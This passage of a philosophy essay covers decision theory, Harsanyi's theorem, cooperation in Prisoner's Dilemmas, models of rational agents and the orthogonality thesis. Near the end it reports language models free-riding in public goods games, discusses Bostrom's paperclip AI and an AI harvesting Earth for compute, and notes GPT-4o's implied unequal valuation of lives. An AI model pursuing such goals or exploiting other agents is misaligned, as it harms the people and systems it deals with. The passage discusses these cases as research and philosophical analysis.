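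But the scale matters to a utilitarian. If the same is true of Bill, the compromise produces a total welfare of 0.36 + 0.36, or 0.72, while dredging one channel produces 1. A utilitarian who adds up w should therefore dredge one channel, although by Harsanyi's theorem the board should choose the compromise. The board is in effect adding up the square roots of each person's w, which gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism and usually regard it as a rival to utilitarianism.

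Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which the character who speaks for him says that his welfare numbers come from introspection and that he can't relate them to anybody's behaviour. Harsanyi didn't accept that there was a scale of welfare separate from the utilities in his theorem. He argued that if we ought to maximise a sum of those utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians.

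Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi by adding assumptions to his theorem. In the harbour case, suppose a utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by adding up w. She considers dredging one channel alone as good as dredging the other alone, and either option better than the compromise. If she also accepts Harsanyi's conditions, a must equal b, and her utility for the compromise must be 0.6(a + b), or 1.2a. She would then have to prefer the compromise, which contradicts her ranking. When there are enough different outcomes, a utilitarian who accepts the conditions can avoid such contradictions only if her welfare scale matches u, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

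Sen's side can still reject one of the conditions. A utilitarian who believes in w might say that Ann's caution about her own gambles gives the board no reason to be cautious on her behalf. The board could then overrule a preference shared by everyone affected, which many people will be reluctant to accept for the sake of a scale that nobody can observe.

### Broome on betterness

John Broome's reply, developed in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to apply the axioms to *betterness* instead of preferences. Ann's ranking then shows which lotteries are better for her, whether or not she prefers them, and the board's ranking shows which are better overall. This solves the problem of mistaken preferences. If Ann wants the north channel dredged but the work would stir up something that poisons her, the poisoning counts against dredging in her ranking.

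It doesn't immediately deal with Sen's objection, because the same ranking of gambles by how good they are for Ann still fits both u and w. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Broome calls the doubt about what the numbers mean "the standard objection". In reply, he suggests that we give meaning to amounts of good by weighing goods against each other, and that weighing them under uncertainty is one way to do this. If the compromise is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of full dredging, we can say that it gives her 60% of the benefit, and we need no further fact to make this true.

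In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think their proposal succeeds as a normative argument.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, also reads the axioms as being about betterness, and argues that the dispute is mostly about words. In her view, when the early utilitarians talked about "happiness" or "well-being", they hadn't settled on one scale for measuring how much better one outcome is than another, so Harsanyi was free to choose u as that scale. She thinks Sen wrongly assumed there was already a definite quantity that Harsanyi had failed to measure.

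The harbour case partly supports her. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and gives Ann and Bill equal weight has to choose the compromise. Calling this utilitarianism about u or prioritarianism about w doesn't change where the dredger goes. The scale affects what the board should do only if it gives people a reason to reject the conditions, as when someone says the board should be less cautious than Ann.

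Broome's version also assumes that betterness satisfies the axioms, including completeness. Completeness is doubtful if a career as a dancer can be neither better nor worse for a person than a career as a doctor, nor equally good. Broome's version also gives up the original plan of deriving the good from rational preference. To apply the theorem, the board must already know which gambles are better for Ann, and it can't find this out just by asking what she would choose.

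## Whether it is rational to be moral

If the harbour board follows Harsanyi's theorem and dredges both channels to half the depth, Ann will be worse off than she would be with a full-depth north channel. She may agree that the compromise is fair and still ask why she should help pay for it. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds this kind of challenge to morality the most troubling, because the challenger accepts that some moral claims are true and denies only that they make any difference.

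One reply is that people who look after only themselves can all end up worse off by their own standards. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Tom owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each would rather have the other's. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to give their cap away or keep it. They will never meet again. Suppose that each values the other's cap twice as much as their own, and that having both caps is worth 1:

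| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tom gives | Tom 2/3, Rose 2/3 | Tom 0, Rose 1 |
| Tom keeps | Tom 1, Rose 0 | Tom 1/3, Rose 1/3 |

If Rose gives her cap, Tom gets 1 by keeping his and 2/3 by giving it. If she keeps hers, he gets 1/3 by keeping his and 0 by giving it. Keeping is better by 1/3 either way, and the same is true for Rose. So both keep their caps and each gets 1/3, though each would have got 2/3 if both had given theirs.

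This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. Game theorists call the two moves cooperating and defecting. The players don't have to be selfish. Even if Tom wanted the red cap for a sick child, he and Rose would face the same table.

The dilemma doesn't show that Tom chose irrationally. He wanted as much as he could get, and keeping his cap got him more than giving it would have. Tom and Rose failed as a pair, but neither was trying to get the best result for both of them.

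### The Foole's question

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks justice is an empty word. The Foole keeps his promises when it benefits him and sees nothing irrational in breaking them when it doesn't. Hobbes is most interested in promises where the other person has already done their part. Hume later described two farmers in this position. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs the other's help. The second farmer expects no help once the first has his harvest in, so he doesn't help today, and both lose their crops.

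Hobbes's main solution is a sovereign who punishes people who break their promises. If Tom had to pay a fine worth more than 1/3 for keeping his cap, he would do better to give it. But the Foole asks about cases where he expects to go unpunished. Hobbes answers that a promise-breaker may profit by luck, but it is still unreasonable to count on it. People need allies to survive, and nobody who knew what the Foole was like would accept him as one. He can stay in a group only through other people's mistakes, and he can't reasonably rely on those.

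This is good advice to a Foole who announces his views, but one who keeps quiet and breaks only promises that nobody can check may have excellent reason to rely on other people's mistakes.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found it self-evident both that a person should seek his own greatest good and that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Prudence and duty usually require the same acts, but sometimes duty requires a person to sacrifice his own good. Sidgwick thought the two would always agree if God rewarded the dutiful, but he couldn't prove that God does. He concluded that without such a guarantee, practical reason contradicts itself.

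Sidgwick also noticed that one can ask the Foole's kind of question about prudence. If someone may ask why he should give up his own happiness for another person's, he may also ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. An egoist can answer that he himself will enjoy the later pleasure. Sidgwick took the difference between one person and another so seriously that he thought this answer couldn't be refuted.

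### Gauthier's cooperators

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without appealing to God or law enforcement. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) summarises Gauthier's conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than to maximise one's own utility in each choice.

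Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for himself given what others do, so he defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she believes will cooperate too, and defects against everyone else. If everyone's character were perfectly visible, constrained maximisers would get a utility of 2/3 from each other, and straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1/3. If character were completely hidden, a constrained maximiser couldn't tell whom to trust. Gauthier thinks real people are *translucent*: others can judge their character better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

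We can work out how translucent they have to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability q, and he exploits her. Otherwise both defect. With the payoffs from the cap game:

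EU(constrained) = r × [p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3] + (1 − r) × [q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1/3]

= 1/3 + [rp − (1 − r)q]/3

EU(straightforward) = r × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/3] + (1 − r) × 1/3

= 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Moving every q to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, and therefore:

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than defectors only if the chance that they recognise each other (p) is more than three times the chance that defectors fool them (q). Suppose p is 80%. If q is 20%, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximisers average 0.43 while defectors average 0.40. If q is 30%, the ratio falls below 3, and constrained maximisers average 0.42 while defectors average 0.43.

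The required ratio of p to q is 11 when one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and 101 when one in a hundred is. Being trustworthy is therefore least advantageous where few people are trustworthy, and the argument doesn't explain how trustworthiness could become common. Even when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser, p must be about twice q. A skilled liar who can raise q for himself alone may do better than everyone else, as the quiet Foole hoped to do.

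Constrained maximising may not be the disposition that benefits us most either. Peter Danielson proposed *reciprocal cooperation*, which means cooperating only when the other player will cooperate if you do and defect if you don't. When Danielson wrote approximations of both strategies as computer programs, they did equally well against each other and against pure defectors. But against someone who cooperates no matter what, the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 1, while the constrained maximiser gets 2/3. So if we should adopt whichever disposition benefits us most, we may have to exploit people who cooperate unconditionally.

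Gauthier's argument also covers only people who have something to offer. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, it makes moral behaviour rational towards those with a similar disposition, because we gain by dealing with them. The smuggler's pilot gains by being a reliable partner to the smuggler, but the people the weapons will wound have nothing to offer him, so the argument gives him no reason to turn back.

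### A rational disposition and an irrational act

Now suppose Tom has become a constrained maximiser, and Rose has recognised this and handed over her cap. Tom would still be better off by 1/3 if he kept his own. Why is it rational for him to give it up?

*Preference's Progress* (1991) sets out two competing standards of rational choice. On the usual theory, a choice is rational if it maximises the agent's expected utility. On one reading of Gauthier, a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Tom got Rose's cap because of his disposition, so by the second standard he acts rationally when he gives her his own.

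Derek Parfit argued that a rational disposition can produce irrational acts. In his example, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. He was rational to take the drug, even though the wild things he does under its influence are irrational. Similarly, Tom may have done well to become trustworthy and still act irrationally when he gives up his cap. Critics add that if he could drop the disposition once Rose had given him her cap, he would benefit from doing so.

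Threats make the difficulty worse. A country may deter a nuclear attack by being disposed to retaliate. If deterrence fails, retaliating kills millions of people and gains nothing, but it would be rational by Gauthier's standard, as he accepted in a 1984 paper on deterrence. In 1994 he changed the standard, so that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. The retaliating country fails this test, but Tom passes it, since he gets 2/3 by exchanging caps and would have got 1/3 if Rose hadn't trusted him.

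The revised test correctly separates promises from failed threats. But it compares keeping a promise with never having been trustworthy, which is no longer an option for Tom at the moment of choice. He can only exchange or cheat. Gauthier has to say that the comparison between those two options isn't the one that matters, as resolute choosers do when they stick to a plan. His best support is that people who always compare the options they have at the moment of choice do worse by their own measure. But Parfit can accept this too, and conclude that it is sometimes useful to be irrational.

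Changing what Tom wants would avoid the problem. If he came to prefer a fair exchange to having both caps, giving would maximise his utility and so be rational on the usual theory. But then he would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Foole could reply that he does not want to change.

The case for judging dispositions is stronger when someone is designing an agent than when an agent is making a choice. Someone who writes a program to exchange caps with other programs that can read its code should plainly write one that those programs can trust. Russell and Subramanian judged acts by the program behind them because computing time is limited, but here the reason for judging the program is that other players respond to the program itself.

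### Meeting again

People usually deal with each other more than once, which gives Tom an ordinary reason to be honest. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability d that he and Rose will meet again with new caps. Each gives until the other keeps, and after that never gives again. If Tom cheats once, he gains 1/3 immediately and loses 1/3 at every later meeting. The average number of later meetings is d + d² + d³ and so on, which is d/(1 − d). Giving is at least as good as cheating if this number is at least 1, so the condition is:

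d ≥ 1/2

In general, d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from exploiting the other player, R from mutual cooperation and P from mutual defection. The calculation is the same if Tom is certain to meet Rose again but values each meeting at a fraction d of the one before. So Tom has to be patient as well as likely to see her again. If both know which meeting will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate at any meeting. They will both defect at the last one whatever happened before, so cooperating at the second-to-last gains them nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting.

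In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs that played the repeated game. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both. It does badly when players make mistakes, because two copies can get stuck taking turns to punish each other. If both played it with even a small chance of error, Tom and Rose would average only 1/2 in a long enough game. In 1985, Per Molander calculated how often a player should forgive a defection to do well with similar players without rewarding stingy ones. With Tom and Rose's payoffs, the answer is half the time. Tit for Tat's success also depended on its opponents. In a close repeat of Axelrod's tournament about twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

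Repetition makes good behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other always to defect, neither gains by cooperating. According to the *folk theorem*, when players are patient enough, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than they could secure alone is an equilibrium. For example, Rose might give every time while Tom keeps his cap at every third meeting. She averages 4/9 and he averages 7/9. She still gets more than the 1/3 she would get if cooperation broke down, so she has no incentive to leave the pattern if each punishes any departure from it. Even equal cooperation may be bad for everyone else. Two companies that keep their prices high are cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at their customers' expense.

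The Foole can accept all of this. He was always willing to keep promises when it was in his interest, and the repeated game shows that it is in his interest more often than he may have thought. But the game gives him no reason to keep a promise made to a dying man with no witnesses.

### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen argued that economists had misdescribed what many honest people do. He distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you are partly helping yourself. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they know is worse for them than another available one.

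Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that the first boy got what he wanted, then. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend do well, he has nothing to complain about. But if he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, he can reasonably be annoyed.

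An economist might say that the first boy preferred being decent to having the large apple, and so was maximising his utility after all. Sen replies that if "preference" means whatever a person chooses, we can no longer infer from a person's preferences what makes him better off. He says that a person with only one ranking to cover his interests, his welfare and his choices is close to being "a social moron". Sen proposes that people also rank these rankings, so that someone could judge it better to act on a less selfish set of preferences than the one he has.

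This helps Tom and Rose. If each acts *as if* they preferred a fair exchange to having both caps, and expects the other to do the same, both give, and each ends up with 2/3 even by their original preferences. Sen has shown that a person can knowingly act against his own interest without being confused, and that a theory on which this is irrational needs an argument. But he hasn't shown that the Foole makes a mistake, because Tom would still do better by his original preferences if he alone went back to acting on them. Commitments can also be bad. For example, a smuggler's pilot might land the weapons at a loss because he gave his word.

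### Does thinking make people selfish?

If people learn to cooperate in daily life, where they usually meet again, they may do so out of habit even when it doesn't benefit them. Someone who stops to think would notice that it doesn't. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this idea in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012).

In one of their experiments, students played in anonymous groups of four. Each had some money and could put any part of it into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Someone who contributes a dollar gets back only 50 cents of it. With $4 each, everyone ends up with $8 if all contribute everything, but a person who keeps his $4 while the others contribute everything ends up with $10. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the hurried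 students contributed a larger share of their money, by 15 percentage points.

However, the researchers left out the many hurried students who had taken too long. People who naturally decide quickly also tend to contribute more, so leaving out the slow ones could by itself make the hurried group look more generous. When other researchers included everyone, the hurried students contributed 49.4% and the others 40.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance in a study of that size.

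Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined repetitions of this experiment by 21 laboratories, with 3,596 participants:

| Hurried minus delayed contributions, in percentage points | Original study | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who obeyed the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for all participants in the replication ran from −2.6 to 1.9, so any effect of the instructions was probably small. Only 34% of the hurried participants met the deadline, which may weaken the experiment as a test of quick decisions, but the instructions did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried participants averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and delayed ones between 22 and 34.

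Other experiments have had mixed results. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, objected that participants could think on the instruction screen before the clock started. When they put the time limit on the instructions themselves, extreme time pressure made people cooperate *less*. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* reports no significant effect of time pressure. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes a study that was designed to get more people to meet the deadline and found more cooperation under pressure. It also notes that none of 12 earlier time-limit studies by groups unconnected with the original researchers found this effect.

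Rand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 51 studies and 15,850 people, and included other ways of encouraging intuition, such as distracting people. Overall, these methods increased cooperation when defecting always paid best, but time pressure alone made a difference of only 1.3 percentage points when all participants were included. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a small positive effect, which depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Participants may have taken those instructions as a hint to be generous. The evidence that hurrying people makes them more cooperative is therefore weak.

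There is better evidence that people carry cooperative habits from one game to another. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand first had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The chance of another round was 7/8 for some people, high enough to make cooperation worth sustaining, and 1/8 for others, too low for that. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers. People from the longer games gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness, and the effect was strongest among those who tended to rely on intuition. This is much like Aristotle's account of becoming just by doing just acts. However, the longer games rewarded cooperation with money, and the shorter ones were equally effective at training people to be selfish.

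### The same question in language models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave a similar four-player game to AI systems. Each model had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without reasoning at length first, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it write out five or six steps of reasoning before answering, it contributed about 60% less often. They then compared models from four companies with counterparts built to reason, or with the same model's reasoning mode:

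| Contributions in 100 trials | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 93 |

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in how long they reason, so training could explain some of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception, since the researchers only switched its reasoning mode on, and it changed least. GPT-4o was also the same model throughout its own test. But the last step that Li and Shirado quote from one trial was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't told the model to care only about its own points. Reasoning from that goal leads to keeping the points, whereas reasoning from the group's total would have led to contributing them. All of these models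 date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o kept contributing, while groups of only o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and the group's contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Groups with more o1 models earned less in total. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a repeated game where models could pay to reward or punish each other. Some ordinary models kept up high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models such as o1 struggled to, even though they could have made defection unprofitable.

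## How agents should be modelled

Economists often model a person as a maximiser with fixed preferences, and choose the preferences to fit what the person does. We can treat language models the same way. In Li and Shirado's game, o1 usually kept its points, which we can explain by assuming that it wanted only its own points. GPT-4o nearly always gave its points away, so to explain its behaviour in this way we have to assume that it wanted something else. Rival approaches start from the culture that formed a person, or from the activities the person takes part in.

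### The billiard player

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of modelling agents as maximisers in a 1953 essay on economic method. He wrote that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths of the balls, could judge the angles exactly by eye, and could calculate instantly. Nobody believes that he works this way, but we trust predictions based on the assumption because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought that economists could similarly predict what firms do by assuming that they maximise profits, since firms that fall far short tend to go out of business.

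An as-if model also works for the veteran pilot, as long as the harbour stays as it was when she learned it. Suppose, though, that someone fits softer cushions to the billiard table overnight and tells the player. A player who actually used the formulas would change one number and play as well as before, while a player who relied on touch would miss for a while. An as-if model can therefore predict well for years and then fail when something changes, which is often when people most need a prediction.

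Billiards also has rules that define winning, and weak players don't become professionals. Most people choose a career or a spouse only once or twice, and competition doesn't remove those who choose badly the way it removes unprofitable firms.

### The agent inside the agent

People's choices often shift with the wording of the options, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment. Some economists treat these shifts as errors and try to recover people's "true" preferences. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to do this in 2001.

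The chart pilot said that arriving late was exactly as good as an 80% chance of arriving early. According to a widely used estimate by Tversky and Kahneman, people treat an 80% chance of a gain as worth only about 61% of the gain. An economist who corrected the pilot's answer for this bias would lower his utility for late arrival from 0.8 to 0.61. With this correction, the pilot should take the short channel whenever the risk of grounding is below 39%, although by his own answer the limit was 20%.

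Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this method posits an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences would appear if the person's psychology didn't interfere. They argued that there is no psychological evidence of such an agent and no psychological account of how it would form its preferences. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. If she feels more like eating whatever is in front, she has made no mistake in reasoning, and reasoning better wouldn't reveal which she truly prefers.

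This is a strong objection to correcting people's preferences without asking them, but it is weaker when they recognise their own mistakes. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in 2022 that many people who had broken an axiom they wanted to follow chose to revise their decisions. But even these people may have been forming a consistent preference for the first time rather than uncovering one they already had.

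Software that books travel for people may ask a language model how much a customer would pay for various flights, fit a utility function to the answers, and then choose a flight. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six language models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The inconsistencies were in the models' judgements about the customer, so the software might choose the wrong flight even for a customer whose own preferences are perfectly consistent.

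### Doing what people like me do

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) starts from culture instead of preferences. It models a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which takes in the situation and predicts how the pattern continues. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. She doesn't have to assign a utility to either fruit to choose between them. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana.

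On this theory, people usually act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Some communities teach and enforce another routine, which is to list the options, work out their consequences and take the option with the highest expected value. A journal may reject an economist's paper for violating the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. On this view, the chart pilot calculates because people with his training use tide tables that way.

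The theory fits some skilled work well. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, whose bows provide most of the meat their people eat. The experts didn't know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow, and most explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". Friedman could say they build bows as if they had solved the physics. But a maker who had only learned the Hadza way might not know what to change when using an unfamiliar wood, as someone who understood the physics would.

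Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler. Rational choice theory needs a mechanism that maximises and a utility function that the modeller supplies, whereas their theory needs only pattern completion. Their theory also explains where preferences come from and why they change. They argue that we should prefer their theory if both explain the same behaviour.

This argument is based on the number of mechanisms and leaves out what goes into them. An economist may need to supply only a few utilities, whereas Leibo and colleagues start with a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Much of what they want to explain is already in the training data. They accept that they presuppose a culture and have less to say about how culture began. The Hadza way of making bows is presumably worth copying because earlier generations kept the designs that brought home meat, and that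 explanation relies on something very like reward. Rats learn from reward without human culture, so explaining both rats and people requires a second mechanism anyway.

The theory can also fit too many outcomes. If a customs officer takes a bribe, we can say he did what corrupt officers do, and if he refuses, that he did what honest ones do. The theory makes a prediction only if we specify the officer's training and situation before he chooses. Researchers can do this with a simulated officer, but not yet with a real one.

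Leibo and colleagues call behaviour rational when it fits the standards of reasoning that a community enforces. They mean this as a description of how people use the word. By that description, the boy who returns runaway slaves may reason perfectly well, because his neighbours reason the same way.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) that rational people don't have goals, in the sense of final ends that their actions serve. Instead, they take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, and a rational action is part of a practice in the way a note is part of a melody. Oakeshott had a similar view of rational conduct, but Grietzer says more about what makes a practice worth continuing.

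His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Mathematicians value many things, including elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. Tao observes that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others. The best work is part of a larger story, building on earlier discoveries and making later ones possible.

Grietzer thinks a mathematician doesn't have to choose between the quality of the proof she is working on and the total amount of good mathematics in the future as her final end, because the best mathematics she can do now is usually also the best mathematical way to bring about good mathematics later. If she cared only about the quality of the proof, it would be unclear why she should care where it leads, and if her final end were only the future total, today's proof would be only a means. The two aims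 conflict only in strange cases, as when a billionaire promises $100 billion for research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

Grietzer's mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, as he puts it: she tries to influence her field by doing good work in it. Someone who wanted only to maximise future mathematics might instead bribe referees or slander rivals.

### Is she maximising after all?

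A defender of the maximiser can reply that any pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the mathematician acts as she does, and 0 to every other history, then she maximises her utility.

Grietzer concedes that we can describe any agent's behaviour as maximising some utility function, but this does little to weaken his argument. We can also describe a stone as maximising the utility of lying where it is, so such descriptions can't be used to predict anything. The representation theorem is different because it starts from preferences that could have violated the axioms.

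The reply has content if we restrict what the utilities may depend on, for example to the results of an act and not the act itself. A maximiser who values honest research must then fake a result if the prize money would pay for enough honest research later, so someone who would never do this isn't a maximiser of that kind.

For someone who values a quality like honesty, The Gradient's essay proposes a utility function with two parts. One scores the honesty of the act itself, up to a limit. The other scores the honesty of the agent's expected later acts, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3:

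| What the researcher could do | This act | Later acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a minor flaw in her data today | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Report it next week, after finishing software that will catch such flaws | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Fake a result that pays for years of honest work | 0 | 3 | 3 |

She accepts a short delay to get much more reliable reports later. But no prize, however large, would make her fake a result, because later acts can never add more than 3. She still maximises utility, but we can't tell whether she would cheat until we know what her utility depends on.

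The practice-based model makes it hard to tell where a practice ends. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician is doing it when it harvests the Earth for computing power. To stop a practice from harming everyone outside it, he relies on qualities such as honesty and kindness, which people can bring to any activity. He thinks these qualities last because kind acts tend to encourage more kindness. But cruel acts can provoke more cruelty, as in a feud, and he accepts that some harmful ways of acting can spread themselves too.

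The models differ in what they predict if, for example, a smuggler doubles his offer to a pilot who has always refused to carry weapons:

| Model of the pilot | Takes as given | Prediction | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | His preferences among outcomes | He is more likely to accept | Preferences that change with the wording |
| Formed by culture | What he has learned that people like him do | He accepts if pilots like him take such offers | Situations his culture has no pattern for |
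| Formed by practices | The standards of what he takes part in | He refuses if the job violates them | Practices that are bad or have unclear limits |

### Clever agents with bad goals

A madman who wants a nuclear war can be perfectly coherent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a more general claim, called the orthogonality thesis, that with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth into them.

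As a claim about what is possible, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny if intelligence means skill in predicting and planning. The expected utility formula works with any utilities. If we reversed the rewards that AlphaZero learned from, it would presumably learn to lose at chess as skilfully as it learned to win. The qualification "more or less" is needed partly because a very simple agent can't have a goal it can't represent, such as proving a difficult theorem.

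*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible in every environment, from a weak version, that each combination is possible in at least one environment. The strong version is doubtful. Suppose someone reliably gives a million paperclips to any AI that stops wanting them, and an AI could make only a hundred by itself. A clever AI that wanted paperclips would take the offer, so no clever AI in that environment would keep wanting them.

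Even the weak version doesn't establish which goals real systems are likely to have. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) points out that we shouldn't expect something merely because it can be built, but also argues that training on text may produce dangerous goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved together with values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect that intelligent creatures will care about certain things, but not that those things will be the right ones, since what a parasite needs is bad for its host. An AI's designers can also choose rewards that evolution would never have produced.

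A moral realist, who thinks there are objective moral facts, can object that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, and would stop. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that this objection needs two claims besides realism, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral facts and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. Velleman's Satan would be a counterexample to the last claim, because he knows what is good and is not moved to do it. The paper accepts that all three claims may be true, though philosophers dispute each of them. It also admits that its defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the kind the realist thinks impossible.

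The paper responds to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued that a machine with truly general intelligence could question its goals as well as pursue them. It may be able to, but it would need a standard to judge them by. If a machine whose goal was to make paperclips judged goals only by how many paperclips they would lead to, it would probably keep the goal it had.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

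An AI needs a fairly stable goal to pursue the wrong one consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that this formula fitted the models' choices as well as possible:

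P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. When Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random, the largest models had cyclic preferences among them less than 1% of the time, while tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

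Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do. An agent that keeps discounting in this way can plan to wait for a larger sum and then take a smaller one once it is available, so hyperbolic discounting isn't a sign of coherence over time.

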